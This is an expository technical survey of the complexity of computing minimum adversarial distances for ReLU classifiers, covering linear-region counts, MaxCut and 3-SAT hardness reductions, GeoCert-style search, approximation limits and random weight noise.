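*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example with two hidden layers. The inputs are x and y. The three ReLUs of the first layer receive x, y and −y, and output a₁, a₂ and a₃. The three ReLUs of the second layer receive −a₁ + a₂ − a₃, a₂ and a₃, and output b₁, b₂ and b₃. The network computes b₁ − b₂ + b₃.

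Suppose the first two ReLUs of each layer are on and the third is off. In the first layer, this requires x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, and the outputs are x, y and 0. The second layer then receives y − x, y and 0, so the pattern also requires y ≥ x. On the wedge where y ≥ x ≥ 0, this network of six ReLUs therefore computes (y − x) − y = −x.

Six ReLUs have 64 conceivable activation patterns, but only seven occur, two of them only on half-lines. The other five occur on pieces with an area, where the network computes three different functions: 0, −x and −y.

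Suppose the class changes when the output is −1 or less, and the starting point is (0.2, 2). On the wedge above, this requires x ≥ 1, and the nearest such point is (1, 2), at ℓ2 distance 0.8. On the neighbouring wedge, where x ≥ y ≥ 0, the output is −y, so it requires y ≥ 1. The nearest point there is (1.1, 1.1), at distance 1.27. The output never falls below 0 on the other pieces, so the minimum adversarial distance is 0.8.

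The two parts of the target region join to form the quadrant x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, which is convex. So a region can have more activation patterns than convex sets needed to cover it. This is one reason "the number of linear regions" is ambiguous. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature that give different counts.

### How many pieces there can be

With one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a hyperplane. If there are n units and d inputs, the hyperplanes cut the input space into at most

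1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For 20 units and two inputs this is 211. On each of these pieces, the units of a second layer also switch along hyperplanes, so 20 more units can cut each piece into at most 211 parts. Three hidden layers of 20 units give at most 211³, or about 9.4 million pieces.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound as O(n^((ℓ−1)d)). Here ℓ includes the output layer, so the network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, each with at most n units. In the example, ℓ is 4 and the expression is 20⁶, or 64 million, which is larger than 9.4 million because the O-notation drops constant factors.

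For a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs, the bound is polynomial in the width. Solving nine million small convex programs is feasible. But the number of inputs is in the exponent, so with four inputs instead of two, the same three layers can produce up to 240 billion pieces. Froese and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that no algorithm does much better than enumeration in the worst case.

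For images, the bound is too large to be informative. With 784 pixels it is 20^2352, or about 10^3060, but 60 ReLUs can have at most 2^60 on/off patterns, about 10^18. A single hidden layer can produce one piece for every pattern if it has no more units than the network has inputs. A trained network may have fewer pieces, and some of them lie outside the box, but the bound gives no reason to expect a manageable number.

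### The graph network

These are only upper limits, and as the quadrant showed, several pieces may merge into one convex set. There are also small networks whose target region really does need an exponential number of convex sets. A graph consists of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Give each vertex i an input x_i between 0 and 1, and let

g(x) = sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges.

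The graph network computes g with two ReLUs per edge, and the class changes when g(x) ≥ τ. The two-pixel classifier is the graph network of a single edge with τ = 0.5. The search starts at the centre of the box, (½, …, ½), where g is 0. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses this network to connect verification with the maximum cut problem, an NP-hard problem on graphs.

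Since g is a sum of convex functions, it is convex, and so is the starting region g(x) < τ. The target region is not convex, because if it contains x, it also contains the mirror image 1 − x, which has the same differences with opposite signs. Their midpoint is the centre, which is in the starting region.

#### The triangle

For a triangle, g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. One of these terms is the difference between the largest and smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the other two add up to the same number. So g is twice that difference.

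With τ = 1, the class changes when some x_i exceeds some x_j by at least ½. There are six ordered pairs of vertices, so the target region is the union of six half-spaces x_i − x_j ≥ ½. All six are equally far from the centre, where the difference is 0, and the dual-norm formula gives the distances:

| Distance | Minimum | A nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ¼ | (¾, ¼, ¼) |
| ℓ2 | √(1/8) ≈ 0.354 | (¾, ¼, ½) |
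| ℓ1 | ½ | (1, ½, ½) |

Under ℓ∞ distance, one value rises by ¼, another falls by ¼, and the third can be anywhere between them. Under ℓ1 distance, the whole change can be in a single value. All these points lie inside the box.

#### Larger graphs

An orientation of a graph gives each edge a direction. For any orientation, let L(x) be the sum, over all edges, of the value at the head minus the value at the tail. For the triangle with edges directed from 3 to 2, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, L(x) = 2x₁ − 2x₃.

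Since |x_i − x_j| is the larger of x_i − x_j and x_j − x_i, g(x) is the maximum of L(x) over all orientations. An orientation reaches this maximum if every edge points to the vertex with the larger value. If the two values are equal, we point the edge to the vertex with the higher number. Then no directed path can return to its starting vertex, so the orientation is acyclic. The target region is therefore the union of the half-spaces L(x) ≥ τ, one for each acyclic orientation.

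No cleverer division needs fewer convex sets, at least for a connected graph with τ ≤ 1. The proof picks one boundary point for each acyclic orientation:

1. Give the vertices different values, equally spaced from 0 to 1, so that the values rise along every directed edge. With N vertices, each edge contributes at least 1/(N − 1), and a connected graph has at least N − 1 edges, so g is at least 1.
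2. Shrink this point towards the centre until g = τ. There, L reaches τ for the chosen orientation and stays below τ for every other one, since any other orientation has an edge that points to the smaller value.
3. Take two such points, p and q, from different orientations. At their midpoint, each L is the average of its values at p and q. No L reaches τ at both points, so each is below τ at the midpoint.

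The midpoint is therefore in the starting region, so no convex part of the target region can contain both p and q, and each acyclic orientation requires a separate convex set.

A connected graph with N vertices has at least 2^(N−1) acyclic orientations, and a complete graph, in which every pair of vertices shares an edge, has one for each ordering of the vertices.

| Graph | Vertices | ReLUs | Half-spaces |
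|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Path | 20 | 38 | 524,288 |
| Complete graph | 10 | 90 | 3,628,800 |
| Complete graph | 20 | 380 | 2.4 × 10^18 |

Even counting the pieces is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the linear regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This is true even for networks that compute the sum of max(0, x_i − x_j) over the edges of a graph. These networks have the same pieces as the graph network because their ReLUs switch at the same places.

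A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has only 999 half-spaces to check. For the graph network built from the complete graph with 20 vertices, checking a million half-spaces per second would take about 77,000 years. Both problems are non-convex, but enumeration is impractical for the graph network because its short description, 380 ReLUs with weights of 1 and −1, produces exponentially many convex pieces.

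This rules out listing the pieces, but not every method. For ℓ1 distance, the corner search for convex starting regions needs at most two queries per vertex in each round, however many half-spaces there are.

### Searching only the piece around the input

The simplest approach is to search only the piece that contains the original image. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) run the network on that image and look for the nearest adversarial example with the same activation pattern. In ℓ∞ distance this takes one linear program for each target label, and they try only the label with the second-highest score. They call the method a convex restriction because it shrinks the set of allowed points, whereas a convex relaxation enlarges it.

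If the piece contains no adversarial example, the program returns nothing. Any point it does return is adversarial, so its distance is an upper bound on the minimum, but a closer adversarial example may have another pattern or another label. For example, suppose a network with one input and one ReLU has the score −x + 6·max(0, x − 1), the class changes when the score reaches 2, and the starting point is x = 0. For x ≤ 1 the ReLU is off and the score is −x, which reaches 2 at x = −2, so the single-piece search returns distance 2. For x > 1 the score is 5x − 6, which reaches 2 at x = 1.6, so the true distance is 1.6.

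Bastani and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a convolutional network for handwritten digits. It found adversarial examples within 20 grey levels (out of 255) for 7.15% of the test images, compared with 1.32% for the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues. Either method can miss examples, so the true share is at least 7.15%. Both took about 1.5 seconds per image. Solving the linear program with all its inequalities from the start would have taken more than two minutes, so Bastani and colleagues began with only the equations and added inequalities when a solution violated them.

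A single piece can also give a lower bound, and sometimes the exact distance. Croce and colleagues compare the distance from the input to the edge of its piece with the distance at which the label would flip if the piece's linear function continued forever. Both follow from the formula for half-spaces. If the flip distance is smaller, it is the exact minimum, because the network is linear up to that point. Otherwise the distance to the edge is a certified radius. In the one-input example, the edge is at distance 1 and the flip at distance 2, so the true distance lies between 1 and 2.

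Under normal training the pieces are small, and the edge of a piece is usually closer to the image than the decision boundary is, at a distance too short to be useful. Croce and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes both the edges and the decision boundary away from the training images. With this term, the single-piece test gave the exact minimum for up to 99% of the test images, depending on the dataset.

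### Walking from piece to piece

For other inputs, a search for the exact minimum has to go beyond the first piece, but only to pieces closer to the input than the nearest adversarial example. The GeoCert algorithm, from Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis's *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), visits these pieces in order of distance.

The algorithm keeps a queue of facets, the flat sides of the pieces, sorted by their distance from the input. It starts with the facets of the piece that contains the input and repeatedly removes the closest facet from the queue. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, the search stops and returns its distance. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the facets of the piece on the other side to the queue. Computing each distance requires solving a linear or quadratic program. Two neighbouring pieces normally differ in the state of a single ReLU, so a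 piece has at most one inner facet per ReLU.

The result is exact. Let z be the nearest point on the decision boundary, at distance d from the input. The straight line from the input to z passes through a series of pieces and crosses each facet between them at a distance below d. The algorithm removes all these facets from the queue before any facet at distance d, so it opens the piece that contains z before it can return a more distant boundary facet. No facet of the decision boundary is closer than d, so the first one to reach the front of the queue gives the true minimum.

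The method relies on the pieces forming a polyhedral complex, which means that they do not overlap and that neighbours meet along whole faces. The boundary of their union then never has more convex parts than the pieces have facets in total. Overlapping pieces do not guarantee this limit. Jordan and colleagues show that the union of k overlapping slabs in n dimensions can have a boundary of about k^(n−1) convex parts, although each slab has only two facets.

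If GeoCert runs out of time, the distance to the last facet it removed is a certified radius. To reduce the work, the algorithm can use an adversarial example from an ordinary attack as an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, and skip every facet beyond that bound. It can also use a bound on how fast the scores can change to postpone pieces where the network is still far from changing its label.

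On networks trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, GeoCert found the exact ℓ2 distance in an average of 4.8 seconds for a network with 70 ReLUs and 21.9 seconds for one with 40, so the number of ReLUs alone doesn't determine the running time. A mixed-integer solver, which treats the state of each ReLU as a yes-or-no variable, was faster on both networks. Neither method finished within five minutes on a third network, which had three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. Within that limit, GeoCert certified radii between 1.36 and 2.50 on five sample images from that experiment.

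GeoCert spends most of its time solving the optimization programs that find the distance to each facet. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) replaces this distance with the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains the facet, which takes one division to compute. The method checks a fixed radius ε and searches every neighbouring piece whose hyperplane is within ε of the input. A hyperplane is never farther away than a facet it contains, so the method may search pieces outside the ball of radius ε, but it never misses one inside. If it empties the queue without meeting a decision boundary, the label can't change within ε.

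The shortcut can fail at the decision boundary because the nearest point on the boundary's hyperplane may lie outside the current piece, where the hyperplane no longer marks a change of label. The method cannot determine whether an adversarial example exists elsewhere on the hyperplane, so it returns "unknown". Fromherz and colleagues compared the three approaches on 100 digit images per network, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and two minutes per image. The table gives the number of images each method left undecided, either by running out of time or by returning "unknown".

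| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Hyperplane search | GeoCert | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 60 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 6 of 20 | 120 | 12 | 42 | 100 |
| 9 of 20 | 180 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 of 40 | 120 | 40 | 73 | 100 |

On the smallest network, the hyperplane search took a median of 0.012 seconds and GeoCert took 11 seconds. In its own test, GeoCert failed to finish on a network with the same hidden layers, but there it had to search out to the true distance, which was at least 1.36 on every sample image. Here it only had to search a ball of radius 0.25, which intersects far fewer pieces. The two networks were also trained differently.

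Any search of this kind is impractical on the graph network if it starts from the centre of the box. All the hyperplanes x_i = x_j pass through the centre, so every facet between two pieces is at distance 0. For the complete graph with 20 vertices, GeoCert would open all 2.4 × 10^18 pieces before it removed a single facet of the decision boundary from its queue.

Training can push facets away from the images. Fromherz and colleagues used the loss term of Croce and colleagues to train a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 ReLUs on pictures of clothing. The hyperplane search decided 93 of 100 images for this network and never timed out. A related training method let the search decide all 100 images for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at radius 0.1. The search proved that the network's label stays the same within that radius for 86 of the images, but that label was wrong for 59 of the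 86.

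## Proofs that the search is hard in the worst case

A large number of convex pieces does not prove that the search is hard, because some method might find the nearest adversarial example without searching each piece. For example, the target region for the graph network of a path with 20 vertices needs 524,288 half-spaces, but a single division gives the minimum ℓ∞ distance. The same division works for other graph networks, but it requires a number that no known algorithm computes quickly for every graph.

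### The maximum-cut formula

In the graph network, the search starts at the centre of the box, where every value is ½, and the class changes when the sum of |x_i − x_j| over the edges reaches τ. The inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of the centre form a cube, in which every value lies between ½ − ε and ½ + ε. To find the largest sum in this cube:

1. Hold all the values but one fixed. The sum is a convex function of the remaining value, so it is largest at one end of that value's range.
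2. Move each value in turn to its better end. The sum never falls, and the result is a corner of the cube. So some corner has the largest sum.
3. At a corner, the vertices form two groups, one at ½ − ε and one at ½ + ε. An edge within a group contributes 0, and an edge between the groups contributes 2ε.

The maximum cut of a graph, MaxCut, is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices. The largest sum within distance ε is therefore 2ε·MaxCut. It reaches τ when

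ε = τ / (2·MaxCut),

and this is the minimum ℓ∞ distance. The formula holds for τ up to MaxCut. Beyond that, the box contains no adversarial example, since Soltanalian shows by the same corner argument that the largest sum in the whole box is MaxCut.

With τ = 1, the triangle has a maximum cut of 2 and a distance of ¼, as before. In a 20-vertex path, the vertices can alternate between the groups, so all 19 edges cross and the distance is 1/38. In the complete graph on 20 vertices, the best split is ten and ten, which gives 100 crossing edges and a distance of 1/200, despite the 2.4 × 10^18 half-spaces.

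These graphs are easy because they are regular, but Richard Karp proved in 1972 that computing the maximum cut of an arbitrary graph is NP-hard. Computing the minimum ℓ∞ distance is therefore NP-hard too, because anyone who knew the distance could get MaxCut by dividing τ by twice the distance.

The proof needs only one hidden layer, weights of 1 and −1, and a convex starting region. The exponential query bounds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance applied to attackers who see only labels, but this proof assumes that the attacker knows the whole network, so the difficulty lies in the computation itself.

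Approximating the distance can also be hard. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that approximating MaxCut within any constant factor below 17/16 is NP-hard, and by the formula the same is true of the distance. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of less than about 6% on every graph network, unless P = NP. Guaranteeing an answer within a factor of 2 is easy. If each vertex is assigned to a group by a coin toss, half the edges cross on average, so MaxCut is at least half the number of edges. It is also at most the number of edges, so for a graph with E edges the distance lies between τ/(2E) and τ/E. For the triangle, these bounds are 1/6 and 1/3.

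For the same network, the nearest adversarial example in ℓ1 distance is easy to find. The convex sum again peaks at a corner, and for a graph with N vertices the ℓ1 ball has only 2N corners, compared with 2^N for the ℓ∞ cube. At a corner of the ℓ1 ball of radius C, one value has moved by C and the others are still ½. The sum there is C times the degree of the vertex whose value moved (the number of edges that meet at it), so the minimum ℓ1 distance is τ divided by the largest degree in the graph. For the triangle, this distance is ½.

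The ℓ1 formula requires τ to be at most half the largest degree, because no value can move by more than ½ without leaving the box. For larger τ, the problem can be hard in ℓ1 distance too. The box contains an adversarial example exactly when MaxCut is at least τ, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard regardless of the distance used.

### The first proofs

The first published proof for ReLU networks used a problem from logic. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching an ℓ∞ ball for an input that receives a chosen label is a special case, since the ball and the condition on the scores are both sets of linear inequalities.

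They started from 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem about true-or-false variables. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues give each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − x, and a clause whose three literals have values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

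1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A clause has value 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which have no meaning as truth values. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude them by adding the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a very small ε, and requiring it to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) set out to repair the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and their expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows why the claim is wrong. The expression is 0 at x = 2ε, for example, and it lies between 0 and ε for every x between 0 and 1, so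 the condition excludes none of these inputs.

The error breaks the reduction. If every input is ½, each literal has the value ½, the three literals of a clause add up to 1.5, and every clause outputs 1. The network therefore accepts this input even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty expression with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

and require it to be 0. The expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this part in a later version of their paper.

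Sälzer and Lange then simplified the construction to a network with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses it has 2n + m ReLUs and computes

sum of |x_i − ½| over the variables − sum of max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) over the clauses.

Within the box, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum lowers the output for every false clause, so the output can reach n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

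The box is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around its centre, where the output is 0. If the class changes at an output of n/2, the centre has an adversarial example within distance ½ exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, a positive rational number and a negative one. The result holds for any choice of the two nonzero numbers.

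### Yes-answers and no-answers

The question "is there an adversarial example within ε?" is in the class NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The obvious certificate is the adversarial example itself, which Katz and colleagues use in their proof. Sälzer and Lange point out that this proof is missing a step, because the example consists of real numbers, which might need too many digits to write down or check in polynomial time.

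The certificate can instead be the activation pattern, with one bit for each ReLU. Solving the linear program for that pattern, or the quadratic program for ℓ2 distance, shows in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern is suitable. This also fills the gap in the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so there is an adversarial example that short. The problem is therefore in NP, and since it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

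The same argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. A network with ten ReLUs has at most 1,024 activation patterns, so the search solves at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs the network has.

Certifying a radius ε means proving that no adversarial example exists within it. This problem is coNP-complete, which means that every false claim has a short disproof and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Here, a single adversarial example is the disproof. The obvious way to prove that a radius is correct is to check every activation pattern. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, some correct radii have no polynomial-length proof that a computer could check efficiently.

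In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) derives membership in NP from a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. A ReLU network can be written as a list of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Sontag's theorem covers every statement of the form "there is an x such that…" about such a list. Guessing the activation pattern is its simplest case.

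Questions with a second quantifier can be harder. For example, searching for a backdoor means asking whether some trigger pattern works on all inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy above NP when the trigger's values come from a finite set. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks therefore cannot replace the search for a trigger, unless levels of the hierarchy coincide.

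Sontag's theorem applies because the only unknowns are the inputs, which the network multiplies only by constants. If the weights are also unknown, for example because a memory fault may have altered them, the network multiplies unknowns by each other. Verification is then complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems about solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Wurm shows that this holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which all the earlier verification problems are solvable in polynomial time.

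### A network that counts satisfied clauses

In the network of Sälzer and Lange, an input between 0 and 1 can have a higher output than the assignment it rounds to. For the clauses "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" and "X₁ or X₄ or X₅", with every variable false, the output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If x₁ rises to 0.3, the first term falls by 0.3, but each of the two clauses subtracts 0.3 less, so the output rises to 0.8. This does not affect whether the output can reach n/2, but it means the largest output is not a measure of how many clauses an assignment can satisfy.

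Soltanalian gives a construction in which it does. Each clause has four ReLUs. For a clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃, three of them compute max(0, q_j − ½), each with an output weight of 2/3. The fourth, the overflow unit, computes max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3), with an output weight of −1. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" the results are:

| True literals | Contribution of the literal units | Value of the overflow unit | Output of the clause |
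|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The overflow unit cancels the extra amount that a second or third true literal would add, so every true clause contributes the same amount. Intermediate values have no advantage over 0 and 1. For example, the input (0.8, 0, 0) gives 0.2, less than the 1/3 at (1, 0, 0), and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gives about −0.07, less than the 0 at (0, 0, 0).

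To see that this holds for a whole formula, round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let δ_i be the distance that x_i moves. For a formula with m clauses, the output can be rewritten as the difference between two quantities:

- The first is a reward for each clause, equal to the average of its three literal values but at most 1/3.
- The second is a penalty of δ_i/3 for every place where variable i occurs in the formula.

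A clause that is true after rounding earns a reward of at most 1/3. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals has the value δ_i of its variable, so its reward is no larger than the penalty for its own three literals. The false clauses therefore contribute at most 0 in total, and no input beats the assignment it rounds to. It follows that

largest output over the box = (m − unsatisfied) / 3,

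where "unsatisfied" is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

Soltanalian checked the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. The corresponding networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. An exact solver found each network's largest output, which matched the value given by the identity up to rounding error.

The exact count matters because Håstad's work also implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. Even a verifier that could only tell these two cases apart would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

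### Settling for an approximate distance

For graph networks, it is easy to approximate the minimum ℓ∞ distance within a factor of 2, but in general it may be impossible to achieve any constant factor efficiently. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum ℓ1 distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0 as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

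The proof starts from set cover. Given some elements and a list of sets, the task is to choose as few sets as possible so that every element is in at least one of them. In the version for inputs of 0 and 1, each set has an input, and 1 means that we choose it. Each element has a hidden unit with the value

1 − max(0, 1 − the number of chosen sets that contain it),

which is 1 if the choice covers the element and 0 otherwise. With n elements, the output is max(0, number of covered elements − n + 1), which is positive only if the choice covers all of them. The search starts with every input at 0. The ℓ1 distance of an adversarial example is then the number of sets it chooses, and the minimum distance is the size of the smallest cover. Any approximation of the distance is an equally good approximation of the smallest cover, which is NP-hard to approximate within (1 − o(1)) ln n.

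With real-valued inputs, the minimum distance can be smaller than the size of the smallest cover. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the smallest cover has two sets. But the input (½, ½, ½) also covers every element, because each element is in two half-chosen sets, and its distance is 1.5. The proof for real inputs adds a hidden unit for each set. A steep unit such as max(0, 100u − 99) would prevent this problem, because it outputs zero until the input u exceeds 0.99. Every set that helps to cover an element then adds at least 0.99 to the distance, so the minimum distance is within 1% of the size of the smallest cover.

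This theorem is consistent with the easy ℓ1 results, because those require a convex starting region, where testing the inputs one at a time is enough. The set-cover network has a non-convex starting region. For example, with two elements and one set for each, the corners (2, 0) and (0, 2) of the ℓ1 ball of radius 2 each cover only one element and keep the original label, but their midpoint (1, 1) covers both and changes the label. No single input can change the label on its own, and the hard part is finding the right combination.

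The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it holds, computing even this approximate ℓ1 distance takes more than 2^(n^c) steps, up to lower-order terms in the exponent, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

When inputs are not confined to a box, approximation can be even harder. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has a positive output anywhere. If the class changes when the output becomes positive, approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example within any factor requires determining whether that distance is finite, which is the same NP-hard problem.

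### Few inputs or narrow layers

The reductions from 3-SAT, set cover and maximum cut all use one input for each variable, set or vertex. The search might therefore be easy for a network with few inputs, even if it has many ReLUs. But with just one hidden layer of n units, the time needed to enumerate the pieces grows like n^d, where d is the number of inputs.

A running time of 2^d·n² would mean about 10^9 steps for 1,000 units and ten inputs, compared with 10^30 for n^d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if an algorithm can solve it in time bounded by some function of d multiplied by a polynomial in the problem's size, where the polynomial's exponent does not depend on d. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a network has a positive output is not fixed-parameter tractable in d, even with one hidden layer. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis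 holds, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, so enumeration is essentially the best method in the worst case. The same lower bounds apply to network verification in general.

Froese and colleagues start their reduction from a graph whose vertices have k colours, and ask whether one can pick a vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. They encode this problem in a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, however many vertices the graph has. The reductions from 3-SAT cannot give such a bound, because their number of inputs grows with the formula.

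Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the depth can grow. A deep network can fold an interval repeatedly. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it 30 times takes 60 ReLUs and produces more than a billion linear pieces.

Two preprints from late 2026 examine how narrow such a deep network can be while verification remains hard. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer. With one ReLU per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the network can compute only a function that has few linear pieces and never switches between increasing and decreasing. The complexity for two or three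 ReLUs per layer is still unknown.

Their proof stores a whole assignment of truth values in the base-4 digits of one number, using 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 are below 0.5, and numbers that begin with 3 are at least 0.75. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it needs a gap like this to switch from one answer to the other. Binary digits leave no gap, because the first digit changes from 0 to 1 at ½.

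Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode an assignment, and the network must not accept them. Bournez and colleagues build a small network of width 2 that, when applied once per variable, outputs 0 only very close to the valid codes. Reading the digits and checking the clauses takes width 3, and a fourth unit carries the result of the validity check to the end. The validity check must be precise because the layers that evaluate the clauses can magnify errors exponentially.

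Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, reach a similar result by a different method. They build a network of width 4 that simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, each time it runs. One of its four values permanently marks an input as invalid once the simulation reads a forbidden digit. This construction implies NP-completeness for ordinary networks of width 4. They also consider feeding the output back into the same network. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, the question of whether the values can ever enter a given region is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

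### Random noise in the weights

All these constructions use carefully chosen weights. In the graph network, for instance, every ReLU switches exactly at the centre of the box. Small random changes to the weights might destroy such coincidences and make the problem easy. The simplex method for linear programs is a precedent. It can be very slow on specially designed problems, but adding random noise to their data makes its expected running time polynomial, which helps explain why the method works so well in practice.

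Soltanalian's theorem rules out such a guarantee for exact verification. In its setting, an adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005, is added to every weight and bias. The noisy values are then clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the resulting networks for every original network, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose units each receive at most three inputs.

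The proof compares the effect of the noise with the gap between the two kinds of formula. For m clauses, the largest output is m/3 for one kind and at most 0.3m for the other, so a threshold halfway between these values is about 0.017m from each. Soltanalian bounds how much each weight can affect the output anywhere in the box. Adding up these bounds shows that the noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average, which is less than the distance to the threshold. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), so a verifier for noisy networks would solve the original problem almost every time.

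The argument works because the gap, like the combined effect of the noise, grows with the size of the formula. It would fail for a reduction in which the two cases differ by a fixed amount, or for much stronger noise. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the bound on the average effect is about 0.18m, ten times the distance to the threshold. Soltanalian's paper is a technical report from July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed.

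### Worst-case theorems and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns an infinite family of networks. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some networks in the family, but the hardness result does not identify a particular network on which all algorithms are slow. The reductions build their networks directly from a formula or a graph, without training. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

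Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, activation patterns. Reluplex still proved several properties of these networks, including robustness around certain inputs. It could skip many of the ReLUs and only occasionally had to check both states of one.

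## Non-convex problems that can still be solved exactly

Some non-convex searches are easy, even though the search is provably NP-hard for ReLU networks. A linear classifier with many classes usually has a non-convex target region, but finding the nearest point in it takes only one short calculation per class. Several other kinds of classifier also allow an exact search, though not all for the same reason.

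### Regions with few convex pieces

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images and gives each new input the label of the closest one in ℓ2 distance. Each decision region is a union of cells, one per training image of that class, and is usually not convex. An altered input z + δ is at least as close to the training image x_j as to the training image x_i when

‖z + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − x_i‖².

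Both sides contain the term ‖z + δ‖², which cancels and leaves a linear inequality in δ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to compute the minimum adversarial distance. For each training image x_j of another class, it finds the shortest δ that brings the input at least as close to x_j as to every training image of the original class. Each search is a convex quadratic program, and the smallest of the resulting distances is the exact minimum. With n training images there are fewer than n programs, each with fewer than n inequalities, so the computation takes polynomial time. If the change is measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance instead, the programs are linear.

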